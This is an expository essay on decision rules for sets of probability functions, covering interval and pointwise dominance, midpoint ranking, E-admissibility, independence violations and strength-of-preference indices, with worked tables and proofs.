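These results can fail when A's lowest value equals the constant. A may then weakly dominate the constant without interval-dominating it, and if P isn't closed, the dominance may even be strict. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare a sure 0.4 with a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs, where the event's probability is above 0.4 and at most 0.75. The bet has a higher expected value under every probability function, but the lower end of its range is 0.4, so interval dominance does not rank it higher.

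Pointwise dominance and midpoint ranking coincide when A differs from B by the same amount on every function. This follows from a more general fact. Let d be A's smallest lead over B on any function and D its largest, counting a deficit as a negative lead. Both of A's ends must be at least d and at most D above the matching ends of B's range, so

d ≤ M(A) − M(B) ≤ D.

If A's lead is always 1, both d and D are 1, and the midpoints differ by 1. If the lead varies but stays positive, the gap between the midpoints is also positive. If A leads on some functions and trails on others, the gap can have either sign, and pointwise dominance does not rank the pair.

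### Six options on one coin

Troffaes compares several rules for choosing among six bets on the coin from the first section, whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The table adds the midpoints to this comparison.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected values | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | 2.49 |
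| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | 1.775 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 to 2.78 | 1.856 |

The six options form fifteen pairs. Interval dominance ranks only one pair, placing option 5 above option 4. Pointwise dominance also ranks option 1 above option 6, with a lead between 0.02 and 0.188. It narrowly fails to rank option 3 above option 4, because option 3 is behind by 0.02 when the probability of heads is 0.28. Endpoint ordering ranks five pairs, and midpoint ranking ranks all fifteen.

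Troffaes also applies *E-admissibility*, which cannot be reduced to a ranking of pairs. An option is E-admissible if, on at least one function in P, its expected value is at least as high as that of every other option. Here option 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 2/5, option 3 is best between 2/5 and 2/3, and option 1 is best above 2/3. Option 5, worth 2.35, is never best, because the best available bet is always worth at least 2.40. That minimum occurs at a probability of 2/5, where options 2 and 3 have equal value.

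| Rule | Options that survive |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 |
| Endpoint ordering | 2, 3, 5 |
| Midpoint ranking | 3 |
| Maximin | 5 |
| Maximax | 2 |

Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. An E-admissible option is best on some function p. No other option is better on p, so none strictly pointwise dominates it, and it is therefore maximal. No option pointwise dominates a maximal option, so none interval-dominates it either, because interval dominance implies pointwise dominance (the first step of the chain).

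With strict dominance and a closed set, the option with the highest midpoint is maximal, because any option that dominated it would have a higher midpoint. The same is true of the winner under any other Hurwicz rule. Troffaes proves this for maximin, and also proves that the maximax winner is E-admissible, because no other option can have a higher value under the function that gives the winner its highest value.

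Endpoint ordering and E-admissibility, by contrast, can each keep options that the other removes. Endpoint ordering discards option 1 because both ends of option 2's range are 0.08 higher. But option 1 is worth most when the probability of heads is highest, which is when option 2 is worth least. If that probability is 0.70, option 1 is worth 2.80 and option 2 only 1.20. Someone who chose between the two bets because of the 0.08 would be ignoring that option 1 is worth 1.60 more in this case, and 1.76 less when the probability of heads is lowest.

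With a single event and an interval of probabilities, midpoint ranking always picks an E-admissible option, because it agrees with expected value at the middle probability (see the previous section). Here that probability is 0.49, and midpoint ranking picks option 3, which is best at that probability. With three or more states, it can pick an option that isn't best under any function in the set.

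### A constant that is never best

Suppose P has three extreme points and contains all their mixtures, and a menu offers three bets and a constant.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Y | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant has the highest midpoint, so midpoint ranking requires choosing it. No other option dominates it, because each bet is worth −2 under one probability function, so maximality also permits it.

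But X, Y and Z add up to 2 under each of the three functions, and therefore under every mixture of those functions. Their average is always 2/3, so at least one of them is worth 2/3 or more. The constant is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it.

The person could also roll a die and take X on 1 or 2, Y on 3 or 4, and Z on 5 or 6. This equal mixture of the three bets is worth 2/3 on every function in P, 1/6 more than the constant, so it dominates the constant even though no single bet does.

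Midpoint ranking doesn't account for this because it evaluates X, Y and Z separately. Each has a midpoint of 0, although no single function in P makes all three worth 0. The equal mixture has a midpoint of 2/3, so midpoint ranking ranks it above the constant if we add it to the menu.

Troffaes's option 5 has the same weakness. Choosing option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.40 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.40 if it lands tails. This is more than option 5's sure 2.35, whatever the probability of heads.

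The rules can also disagree in a different way when one option has a constant payoff. In another example from Schervish and colleagues, the probability of an event is between 0.25 and 0.75. One bet pays 1 if the event occurs, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. Maximin selects the constant, E-admissibility allows only the two bets, and maximality allows all three options. Both bets have midpoints of 0.5, so midpoint ranking rejects the constant, as E-admissibility does.

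### Why a mixture usually exists

Maximality and E-admissibility agree on a menu of two options, because an option that its rival does not dominate is at least as good as that rival on some function. They can differ on larger menus, because an option may be beaten on every function without any single rival beating it on all of them. Schervish and colleagues prove that if P is closed and convex, any option that is not best on any function is worse on every function than some mixture of options that are each best on at least one. Peter Walley had already shown that the two rules agree for closed convex sets if the menu includes all mixtures of its options.

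For a finite menu, John von Neumann's minimax theorem explains why such a mixture exists. In the relevant game, one player picks an option and an opponent picks a function in P. The first player receives the amount by which the option's expectation under that function exceeds the constant.

1. If the opponent has to choose first, the player can always get a positive lead, because the constant is not best on any function.
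2. P is closed, so there is a smallest amount that the opponent can hold the player to, and this amount is also positive.
3. By the minimax theorem, the player can guarantee the same amount when choosing first, by picking a suitable mixture.
4. That mixture is ahead of the constant by at least this amount on every function in P.

In the example, the amount is 1/6. The opponent can limit the player to this by choosing the equal mixture of the three functions, under which X, Y and Z are all worth 2/3.

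The argument requires P to be convex. Adding mixtures of functions to P leaves every range and every strict pointwise comparison unchanged, but can change which options are E-admissible. If P in Troffaes's example contained only 0.28 and 0.70, option 2 would be best at 0.28 and option 1 at 0.70. Option 3, which is best only in between, would no longer be E-admissible, although its midpoint would still be the highest.

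Levi's original version of E-admissibility assumed a convex set of probability functions. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues drop this assumption in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022). They start from options that a person is known to reject and find the probability functions compatible with those rejections. In their three-state example, these functions must give the second state a probability below 0.2 or the third a probability below 0.3, and must also meet some other limits. The resulting set is not convex. One option gives 1, −3 and 1 in the three states, another gives 1, 1 and −2, and the last gives 0 in every state. The table shows two functions from the set, chosen for illustration, and their equal mixture, which lies outside it.

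| Probabilities of the three states | First option | Second option | Sure 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.38, 0.29 | −0.52 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.42, 0.19, 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.375, 0.285, 0.34 (not in the set) | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0 |

Decadt and colleagues show that the sure 0 isn't best on any function in the set. But no mixture of the other two options beats it on every function, because a mixture has a positive value on the function in the top row only if it gives the first option a weight below 0.2, and on the function in the middle row only if that weight is above 0.41. A person who accepts this set can therefore reject the sure 0 because it is never best, but not because some mixture is always better.

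Mixtures can also fail when P is convex but neither closed nor open. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the first two. The options are a sure 0.2, a bet worth p₁, and a bet worth 0.2 − (2p₁ − p₂). P contains the functions with p₁ up to 1/3 and p₂ below 2p₁. When p₁ is above 0.2, it also contains those with p₂ equal to 2p₁.

The third option is never best. If p₂ is below 2p₁, it is worth less than the sure 0.2. If p₂ equals 2p₁, it is worth exactly 0.2, but p₁ is then above 0.2, so the bet is better. But no mixture of the other two options beats it under every function. With any weight on the bet, the mixture is worth less than the third option under some functions where p₁ is below 0.2 and p₂ is very close to 2p₁. Without any weight on the bet, the mixture is the sure 0.2, which ties with the third option when p₂ equals 2p₁.

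If we add the function with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the third option becomes E-admissible, because all three options are worth 0.2 under that function. No strict pairwise preference changes. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility can distinguish between sets of beliefs that pairwise comparisons cannot, even when a person is free to mix options. This affects what a theory can express, but few practical decisions will depend on one boundary function.

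### Whether a mixture counts against an option

Troffaes suggests that a person should perhaps not regard option 5 as optimal, since a mixture is better on every function. This objection does not apply to E-admissible options. Each of them is best on some function p, and no mixture can have a higher value on p because a mixture's value is an average of the values of the options in it.

Bradley rejects the argument because a person choosing from a particular menu has no obvious reason to care that an option would lose on a larger one. Bradley also objects to how E-admissibility behaves as menus grow. Suppose nothing is known about a coin. One bet wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, another wins 10 on tails and loses 5 on heads, and declining both pays 0. Declining is E-admissible when only one of the bets is on offer but not when both are, because whatever the probability of heads, at least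 one bet has an expected value of 2.5 or more. Bradley thinks an option that is acceptable against each rival separately should still be acceptable against them together, and maximality satisfies this condition.

This may not be a fault in E-admissibility. Either bet might be bad, but they cannot both be bad, so having both available gives the person a reason not to decline. That reason is only practical if they can act on it, though, and they still don't know which bet to take.

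A coin toss would solve that problem, so whether to rule out the constant seems to depend on whether the person can use one. If mixtures are available, they should be counted among the options, and pointwise dominance then excludes the constant without appeal to E-admissibility. If they are not, no available option is better than the constant on every function, and the case against choosing it is weaker.

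Even with a die at hand, the mixture in the earlier example is worth 2/3 on every function only to someone who will do what the die selects. Suppose it selects X. The person can now choose between X, which ranges from −2 to 2, and a sure 0.5. Maximality permits them to switch to the constant, and midpoint ranking requires it. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several attempts to justify choosing at random and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

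Combining E-admissibility with another rule has its own problems. Levi proposed using maximin to choose among the E-admissible options. Bradley, citing Teddy Seidenfeld, shows what can go wrong with three bets on a coin of unknown bias:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| v | −1 | 8 | −1 |

If only t and u are available, both are E-admissible, and maximin selects u. If v is added, u is no longer best on any function, because on every function at least one of t and v is worth 4.2 or more. Maximin then selects t over v. Adding v changes the person's choice from u to t, even though they don't want v.

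Using midpoints instead of maximin would not avoid this. When the person chooses between only X and the constant in the earlier menu, both are E-admissible and the constant has the higher midpoint, so the person takes it. Once Y and Z are added, the constant is no longer E-admissible, and X becomes permissible, tied with Y and Z.

Bradley concludes that pointwise dominance is a necessary condition on rational choice and that every stricter rule considered has some defect. On this view, maximality excludes bad options but does not establish that the rest are good, so the constant in our example can be permissible without being a good choice.

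Elliott Thornley draws a stronger conclusion in an essay on "third actions", which won the EA Forum's competition on cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Thornley disputes DiGiovanni's argument that our understanding of consequences is so coarse that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on the basis of its total consequences. This conclusion holds only if no available action dominates another. But if an action is not best on any function, then under the usual assumptions a mixture dominates it, and the person is justified in preferring the mixture. Thornley therefore proposes that people avoid such actions and choose one that is strictly best on at least one function.

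Thornley suggests looking for actions that are not best on any function in P by comparing each action with close variants. Someone considering a gift of $50 could ask whether any function makes it better than both $49 and $51. But if none does, the three gifts may be tied, and a gift that ties for best on some function is still E-admissible. The test would have to show that, for every function, one of the variants or some other action is strictly better, which is much harder.

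Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument interesting but was not persuaded that it should have much influence on what people do. Clifton called being strictly best on one function a "very thin form of support", because the same action may look terrible on another. For someone who works at a relatively responsible AI lab, for example, staying might be best on one function and terrible on another, on which the best choice is to leave and push for a pause in AI development. In the coin example, option 1 is likewise the best of the six bets when the probability of heads is 0.70, but at 0.28 it is worth only 1.12, less than half of what option 5 pays for certain.

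## Adding the same consequences to both options

Most of what happens in the world is the same whichever option a person takes. Choosing between two charities does not affect how much fish suffered a million years ago, or how well the donor's pension fund does. These things may be good or bad, and very uncertain, but it is natural to think they should not affect how the charities rank.

*Independence* turns this thought into a condition on rankings. For any options A, B and Z,

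A ranks above B exactly when A + Z ranks above B + Z,

where A + Z pays A(s) + Z(s) in each state s. Pointwise dominance always satisfies this condition, because on every function p

E_p(A + Z) − E_p(B + Z) = E_p(A) + E_p(Z) − E_p(B) − E_p(Z) = E_p(A) − E_p(B).

Z may be worth far more under one probability function than under another, but under each function it adds the same amount to A and B. A therefore beats B under the same functions as before, and by the same amounts. Economists usually state independence by mixing A and B with Z in the same proportion, instead of adding Z to each. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that Bewley's ranking satisfies that version too, for the same reason.

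### Hiding an interval-dominance ranking

Suppose A is a sure 1 and B is a sure 0, so A interval-dominates B. Add to both a prospect Z whose expected value ranges from −5 to 5 across the set of probability functions. The expected value of A + Z then ranges from −4 to 6, and that of B + Z from −5 to 5. These ranges overlap, so neither option interval-dominates the other, even though A + Z is better than B + Z by 1 under every probability function.

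This can happen whenever P contains more than one function. Some option then has a range with positive width, and if we multiply its payoffs by a large enough number, the width exceeds 1. Interval dominance therefore satisfies independence only when P contains a single function.

Adding Z to both options can remove the ranking but cannot reverse it. If A interval-dominates B, then A has a higher expected value than B under every probability function, so A + Z also has a higher expected value than B + Z under every function. B + Z therefore cannot interval-dominate A + Z, since that would require B + Z to have the higher expected value under every function.

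Adding a shared prospect can also produce a ranking. If Z is −B, we compare A − B with a sure 0. When P is closed, the range of A − B lies above 0 exactly when A strictly pointwise dominates B. So A strictly pointwise dominates B exactly when A + Z interval-dominates B + Z for some Z. Anyone who accepts both interval dominance and independence must therefore accept every ranking that strict pointwise dominance gives.

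Echenique and colleagues suggest that not imposing independence may be an advantage, since experiments often find people violating it. They explain that a person in Bewley's theory understands each option state by state and can therefore see that Z cancels, while someone who has only the ranges cannot. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* adds that Z can make a comparison harder. In its example, two bets each pay 0 or 1, depending on whether an unknown number ω falls in the lower or upper half of the interval from 0 to 1. If we mix each bet with a prospect that pays 10ω², the person has to keep track of a continuous spread of payoffs. These are good explanations of why people violate independence, but they don't give someone who can see that Z cancels a reason to violate it.

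### Reversing a midpoint ranking

Under midpoint ranking, adding the same prospect to both options can turn a preference for A into a preference for B. Jesse Clifton raised this objection during the EA Forum's event in August 2026, in reply to Magnus Vinding, who had proposed midpoints as one simple way to compare options when neither dominates. Vinding answered with an example in which the set of probability functions, P, has four extreme points.

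| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A's midpoint is higher by 1 without Z, and B's is higher by 1 with Z. The same is true of each end of the range, so the rankings given by endpoint ordering and by the Hurwicz rule for every α also reverse.

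Adding Z reverses the midpoint ranking because that ranking in effect compares A and B on only two of the four functions, and Z changes which two. Without Z, both options reach their highest value on function 1 and their lowest on function 4, and A leads by 1 on both functions. With Z, both options reach their highest value on function 3 and their lowest on function 2, and B leads by 1 on both. Because of ties, some of these highest and lowest values also occur on other functions.

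Many shared prospects are harmless. If some function gives both A and Z their highest values, and some function gives both their lowest, then

M(A + Z) = M(A) + M(Z).

When the same is true of B, adding Z moves both midpoints by the same amount and doesn't change their order. This happens if Z is constant, if its value rises and falls with both options, or if it depends on something unrelated to them and P contains every combination of the probabilities involved. The pension fund in the opening example therefore cannot reverse the order of the charities if its prospects are unrelated to theirs.

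Reversals require *hedging*, which means that Z does badly where an option does well, or the other way round. Here Z is bad on function 1, where A is at its best, and good on function 4, where B is at its worst. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2023) similarly explains violations of independence by an added prospect that offsets the variation in one option but not in the other. Hedging cannot cause a reversal when everything depends on a single event, because midpoint ranking then agrees with expected value at the middle probability.

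A large Z can determine which functions give both options their highest and lowest expected values, and therefore which option has the higher midpoint. Suppose Z is worth 100, 0, 0 and −100 under the four functions. Both options then have their highest value under function 1 and their lowest under function 4, and A's midpoint is higher by 1. If Z is instead worth 0, 100, −100 and 0, the highest and lowest values come from functions 2 and 3, and B's midpoint is higher by 1. In each case, ranking by midpoint is the same as ranking by expected value under an equal mixture of the function under which Z is best and the one under which it is worst.

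Maximin has a similar problem. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to it, that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. If a shared disaster makes one probability function the worst for every option, maximin compares the options on that function alone. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that violations of independence take a ranking far from expected value only if they remain substantial for large payoffs. The violations by maximin and midpoint ranking do remain substantial, because doubling every payoff doubles them.

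Adding Z to both options doesn't change A's lead over B under any probability function in P. As the previous section showed, the gap between their midpoints always lies between the smallest and largest of these leads, so Z can only move the gap within that range. In Vinding's example the leads run from −1 to 1, and Z moves the gap from one extreme to the other. If A strictly dominates B and P is closed, the smallest lead is above 0, so A keeps the higher midpoint whatever we add to both options.

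Under weak dominance, the dominant option's smallest lead may be 0, and adding Z to both options can then create or break a tie between their midpoints. The two options from the previous section, worth 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0.5, 2 on three functions, have equal midpoints. Adding a prospect worth 5 on the middle function and 0 on the others changes the midpoints to 3 and 2.75. No shared prospect can give the dominated option the higher midpoint, so strict reversals happen only between options that neither version of dominance ranks.

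### Taking the midpoint of the difference

One repair is to rank A above B when the midpoint of the range of A − B is above 0, as described in the section on midpoints. This rule satisfies independence because Z cancels in the subtraction. In Vinding's example, A − B ranges from −1 to 1 with or without Z, so A and B tie in both cases.

But the rule can produce cycles, and the margins need not be equal as they were in the earlier example:

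| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| B | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A − B | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B − C | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| C − A | −1 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Someone who holds A would pay 0.1 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. They would end up with A again and 0.3 less. Under each probability function the three differences add up to 0, so no single function could produce the cycle, but the midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.5.

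We could remove the cycle by measuring every option against one fixed baseline. The ranking then depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Midpoint of A − baseline | Midpoint of B − baseline | Midpoint of C − baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | C |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | A |
| C | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | B |

"Doing nothing" is often ambiguous as a baseline, though it may seem the natural one. For someone with a standing monthly donation, it could mean letting the next payment go through or keeping the money.

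When there are only two options, the midpoint of the difference gives the same answer as *minimax regret*. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) defines an option's regret under a model as how far it falls short of the best available option under that model. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If we treat each function in P as a model, A's largest regret is 2 and B's is 3, so the rule picks A.

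Minimax regret avoids cycles by considering the whole menu at once, but this means that removing an option the person would not have chosen can change their choice. When A, B and C are all available, their largest regrets are 4, 3 and 3, so B and C tie. If we withdraw A, B's largest regret falls to 2 while C's stays at 3, so only B is acceptable.

*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) has a similar example, in which a player puts the probability of an opponent's move between 0.25 and 1. The player is indifferent between three actions when all are available, but once one is unavailable, only one of the other two is acceptable. No preference ordering can describe these choices. Minimax regret can also lead someone to choose a plan and then want to abandon it after seeing the data, as Lim and Park show.

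Bikhchandani and Segal argue in *Transitive regret* (2011) that preferences based on regret must be intransitive unless they reduce to expected utility. Their result concerns a single known probability function, not a set. It also calls for some caution, because Chang and Liu found counterexamples to a related proposition in the 2011 paper, which they present in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (2024).

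### What a complete ranking has to give up

A theorem explains why each repair creates a new problem. Suppose P has n extreme points, so that n expected values describe each option, and suppose for simplicity that every list of n numbers is the profile of some option. We want a ranking of profiles that satisfies independence and is also

- *complete*, so it ranks every pair, possibly as a tie;
- *transitive*;
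- *continuous*, so small enough changes to two profiles do not overturn a strict ranking;
- *monotone*, so an option that is better on every function ranks higher.

The only rankings that meet all these conditions compare options by one fixed weighted average of the n values. The lecture slides *De Finetti and the Dutch books* prove this for payoffs in n states, and the proof carries over to expected values on n functions:

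1. By independence, we can subtract B from both sides, so A ranks at least as high as B exactly when A − B ranks at least as high as 0. To know the whole ranking, we need only know which profiles are at least as good as 0.
2. If X and Y are both at least as good as 0, then X + Y is at least as good as Y, and therefore at least as good as 0. X/2 must also be at least as good as 0, since if it were worse, adding it to itself would give something worse still. With continuity, it follows that any mixture of profiles at least as good as 0 is at least as good as 0. By similar reasoning, any mixture of profiles worse than 0 is worse than 0.
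3. By completeness, every profile is in one of these two convex sets. Two convex sets that together fill the whole space have a flat boundary. There are therefore weights w₁ to wₙ such that a profile x₁ to xₙ is at least as good as 0 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 0.
4. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and we can rescale them to add up to 1.

Because expected value is linear in the probabilities, this weighted average is the option's expected value under one mixture of the n functions. The person therefore ranks options exactly as someone with that single probability function would, even if they still describe their beliefs with a set.

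Independence can be required in fewer cases, but Principi and colleagues show that the choice of cases matters. If we require it only where the added prospect moves in the opposite direction to the option, and so hedges it, a single probability function still follows. If we require it only where the two move together, other rankings become possible, including a well-known model by David Schmeidler. Midpoint ranking meets this weaker requirement when "together" means that the two expected values rise and fall together across the functions in P. An argument for or against independence therefore has to address hedging.

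Comparing decision rules by the conditions they satisfy goes back at least to Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*. The rules discussed here each give up something different:

| Rule | Ranks every pair | Transitive | Independence | Same ranking on every menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | no | yes | no | yes |
| Pointwise dominance | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Midpoint ranking | yes | yes | no | yes |
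| Midpoint of the difference | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | within one menu | yes | no |
| Expected value on one function | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Maximin has the same entries as midpoint ranking. Halpern and Leung (2013) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that maximin satisfies independence only when the added prospect is constant. E-admissibility does not fit in the table because it does not rank pairs, but Schervish and colleagues point out that it respects a form of independence. If two options are both inadmissible, a mixture of them added to the menu is also inadmissible.

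Whether pointwise dominance gives up completeness or transitivity depends partly on how it is described. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) mentions a rule studied by Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper, under which A is at least as good as B if A is at least as good on *some* function in P. This rule ranks every pair and satisfies independence, and its strict rankings are those of strict pointwise dominance. The pairs that dominance leaves unranked become ties, but these ties are not transitive, because slightly improving one option need not break them.

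*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) takes another approach, with two rankings. The first is pointwise dominance, which it treats as the ranking on which a group of experts would all agree. The second uses maximin to complete the first. This second ranking violates independence, as the theorem implies it must unless it reduces to a ranking by a single probability function.

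### Whether it matters how values pair up

Clifton regards the reversal as a serious fault in a ranking that is supposed to tell us which option has the better consequences. Whichever function in P is right, adding Z to both options doesn't change how much better or worse A is than B. The person knows this beforehand, so Z seems to give them no reason to change their mind.

Vinding agrees that shared consequences should never change which outcome is better once all the facts are known, but thinks this may not hold for the comparison made beforehand. The person is then comparing what they can expect from each total, and Z can affect the two totals differently. If what matters is how high or low each total's expected value might be, and not how A and B compare on the same function, the person should switch from A to B when Z is added. Vinding also argues that we should weigh this oddity against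 those of other rules. Maximality leaves A and B unranked both before and after Z is added, but Vinding finds its failure to rank some lopsided pairs much harder to accept than the switch.

To find the range of A + Z, we have to know what A and Z are each worth on the same function. Someone who knew only that each ranges from −1 to 1 could say only that the total lies between −2 and 2. So on this view, the person has to match values by function to work out each total, then ignore the same information when comparing the totals. That is consistent, but it needs a reason, and we can't defend interval dominance here by saying that the person has only the ranges.

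Caution could be a reason to let Z affect the ranking, since someone who wants the total to be acceptable on every probability function should care whether Z offsets the worst case of one option. But this supports maximin better than midpoint ranking, because narrowing a range without moving its midpoint makes no difference to a midpoint ranking. In Vinding's example, all the ranges have a width of 2, so Z has not made either option safer.

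The problem gets worse when the shared background is large. Suppose a person knows nothing about whether fish can suffer or whether a fish-welfare programme works. Donating to the programme is worth 10 if fish can suffer and the programme works, and 0 otherwise. Donating to another charity is worth 4 for certain. The expected value of donating to the programme ranges from 0 to 10, with a midpoint of 5, so midpoint ranking favours the programme.

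Including past suffering adds −1,000 to the total for both charities if fish can suffer. The total with the programme then ranges from −1,000, if fish can suffer and the programme fails, to 0, if they cannot suffer. Its midpoint is −500. The total with the other charity ranges from −996 to 4, with a midpoint of −496, so that charity now ranks higher. The programme's success no longer affects the ranking, because the total when it succeeds is at neither end of the range. The other charity would still rank higher if success were worth 900 instead of 10.

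A defender of midpoint ranking can avoid this result by leaving the past out of the totals. But the defender then concedes that at least some shared consequences should not matter, and needs a principled way to decide which ones to leave out. Leaving out everything the two charities have in common means ranking them by the midpoint of the difference, which leads back to the cycle.

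## Whether dominance should decide or only break ties

Pointwise dominance leaves many pairs of options unranked, and midpoint ranking violates independence. Someone who sees merit in both rules can combine them, but must then decide whether dominance takes priority or only breaks ties in the midpoint ranking.

### Four roles for dominance

Pointwise dominance could play any of four roles when a person compares options A and B:

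- *Only ground.* A ranks above B exactly when A dominates B. This is the ranking behind maximality.
- *Decisive.* If one option dominates the other, it ranks higher. If neither dominates, the option with the higher midpoint ranks higher.
- *Tie-breaker.* The option with the higher midpoint ranks higher. If the midpoints are equal and one option dominates the other, it ranks higher.
- *No role.* Only the midpoints count.

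Vinding's proposal lets dominance decide. It comes from an essay that, according to Aldred and Tremlett, shared second place in the cluelessness competition. Vinding offered it as a simple example of a wider family of rules, without claiming it was the best.

The decisive rule and the tie-breaking rule rank every pair of options in the same order. The proof needs only one fact from the chain of implications: if A dominates B, then M(A) ≥ M(B).

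1. Suppose the decisive rule ranks A above B. If neither option dominates, then M(A) > M(B), and the tie-breaking rule ranks A higher too. If A dominates B, then M(A) is either higher than M(B) or equal to it. If it is higher, the midpoints already put A first. If it is equal, dominance breaks the tie in A's favour.
2. Suppose the tie-breaking rule ranks A above B. If M(A) > M(B), then B does not dominate A. Either A dominates B or neither dominates, and the decisive rule ranks A higher in both cases. If M(A) = M(B), then A must dominate B, and the decisive rule ranks A higher for that reason.

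The proof works for strict and for weak dominance, as long as both rules use the same version. It also extends to larger finite menus. One procedure discards every dominated option and then picks the highest midpoint among the rest. The other takes the options with the highest midpoint and then discards any that another option dominates. Both procedures select the same options, because anything that dominates an option with the highest midpoint must have that midpoint too.

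Giving dominance no role changes the order only when one option dominates another with the same midpoint, which can happen only if the dominance is weak or the set is not closed. So for nearly all pairs, the choice among the last three roles matters only if something depends on how *strongly* a person prefers A to B.

### A measure of strength

Vinding thinks that preferences between options should come in degrees, as beliefs do, and that a slightly better reason for an option should make the preference for it slightly stronger. The strength of the preference could then guide how heavily a person backs the favoured option, and how much effort they put into gathering information first.

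The simplest version compares an option with a null option, which is worth 0 on every function. If A's range runs from below 0 to above 0, its degree of betterness is

D(A) = (low(A) + high(A)) / (high(A) − low(A)).

D is the share of the range that lies above 0 minus the share that lies below. When the range extends to both sides of 0, this equals the midpoint divided by the half-width. In the earlier example, supporting a pause in AI development was worth between −0.1 and 0.3. Three quarters of that range is above 0 and one quarter is below, so D is 0.5. If the whole range is above 0, D is 1, and if the whole range is below 0, D is −1. If an option is worth exactly 0 on every function, D is 0.

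As the lower end of a range rises towards 0, D rises smoothly towards 1, so it doesn't jump when dominance begins. The project with a direct benefit of 10 and indirect effects between −h and h has a range of 10 − h to 10 + h, and its D is 10/h once h is above 10. Raising h from 9.9 to 10.1 removes the preference for the project under maximality but lowers D only from 1 to 0.99. If h is 100, D is 0.1.

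D is not suitable for ranking several options, as Vinding notes. A range of 0.001 to 0.002 gets a D of 1, while a range of −0.001 to a billion gets slightly less than 1. To compare two options directly, Vinding uses a more general strength index,

CD(A, B) = (M(A) − M(B)) / (h_A + h_B),

where h_A and h_B are the half-widths of the two ranges. The sign of CD shows which option has the higher midpoint. If B is the null option, CD(A, B) equals D(A). Sengupta and Pal had introduced an index with the same structure in 2000, in work on ranking intervals, where it goes by the name of "acceptability index". Vinding arrived at it independently.

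The index is easier to understand using the subtraction of ranges from the section on interval dominance. Subtracting B's range from A's gives an interval with midpoint M(A) − M(B) and half-width h_A + h_B, and CD is D applied to this interval. CD is 1 when the bottom of A's range touches the top of B's. A gap between them would push CD above 1, so we cap it at 1, and at −1 in the reverse case.

If A ranges from −1 to 100 and B from −100 to 1, for example, CD is 99/101, or about 0.98. If neither option dominates the other, maximality treats this pair the same as one with identical ranges.

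A low CD can be a useful warning. In Loui and colleagues' berry example, the midpoints at 99% confidence are −3 for eating the berry and −2.75 for leaving it, so midpoint ranking favours leaving it, although eating it interval-dominates at 75% confidence. Loui and colleagues mention this reversal as a point against midpoints. But CD in favour of leaving the berry was only 0.25/15.75, or about 0.016, so a person who checked the strength of the ranking would have had little confidence in it.

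### A full preference that depends on one value

The decisive rule and the tie-breaking rule assign different strengths to the same rankings. Under the decisive rule, a dominating option gets a strength of 1, and CD applies to the remaining pairs. Under the tie-breaking rule, CD gives the strength for every pair, so when dominance breaks a tie, the strength is 0 even though one option ranks higher.

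The pair used to introduce pointwise dominance shows how large the difference can be. A is worth 1, 51 and 101 on three functions, and B is worth 0, 50 and 100. The midpoints are 51 and 50 and both half-widths are 50, so CD is 0.01, whereas the strength under the decisive rule is 1.

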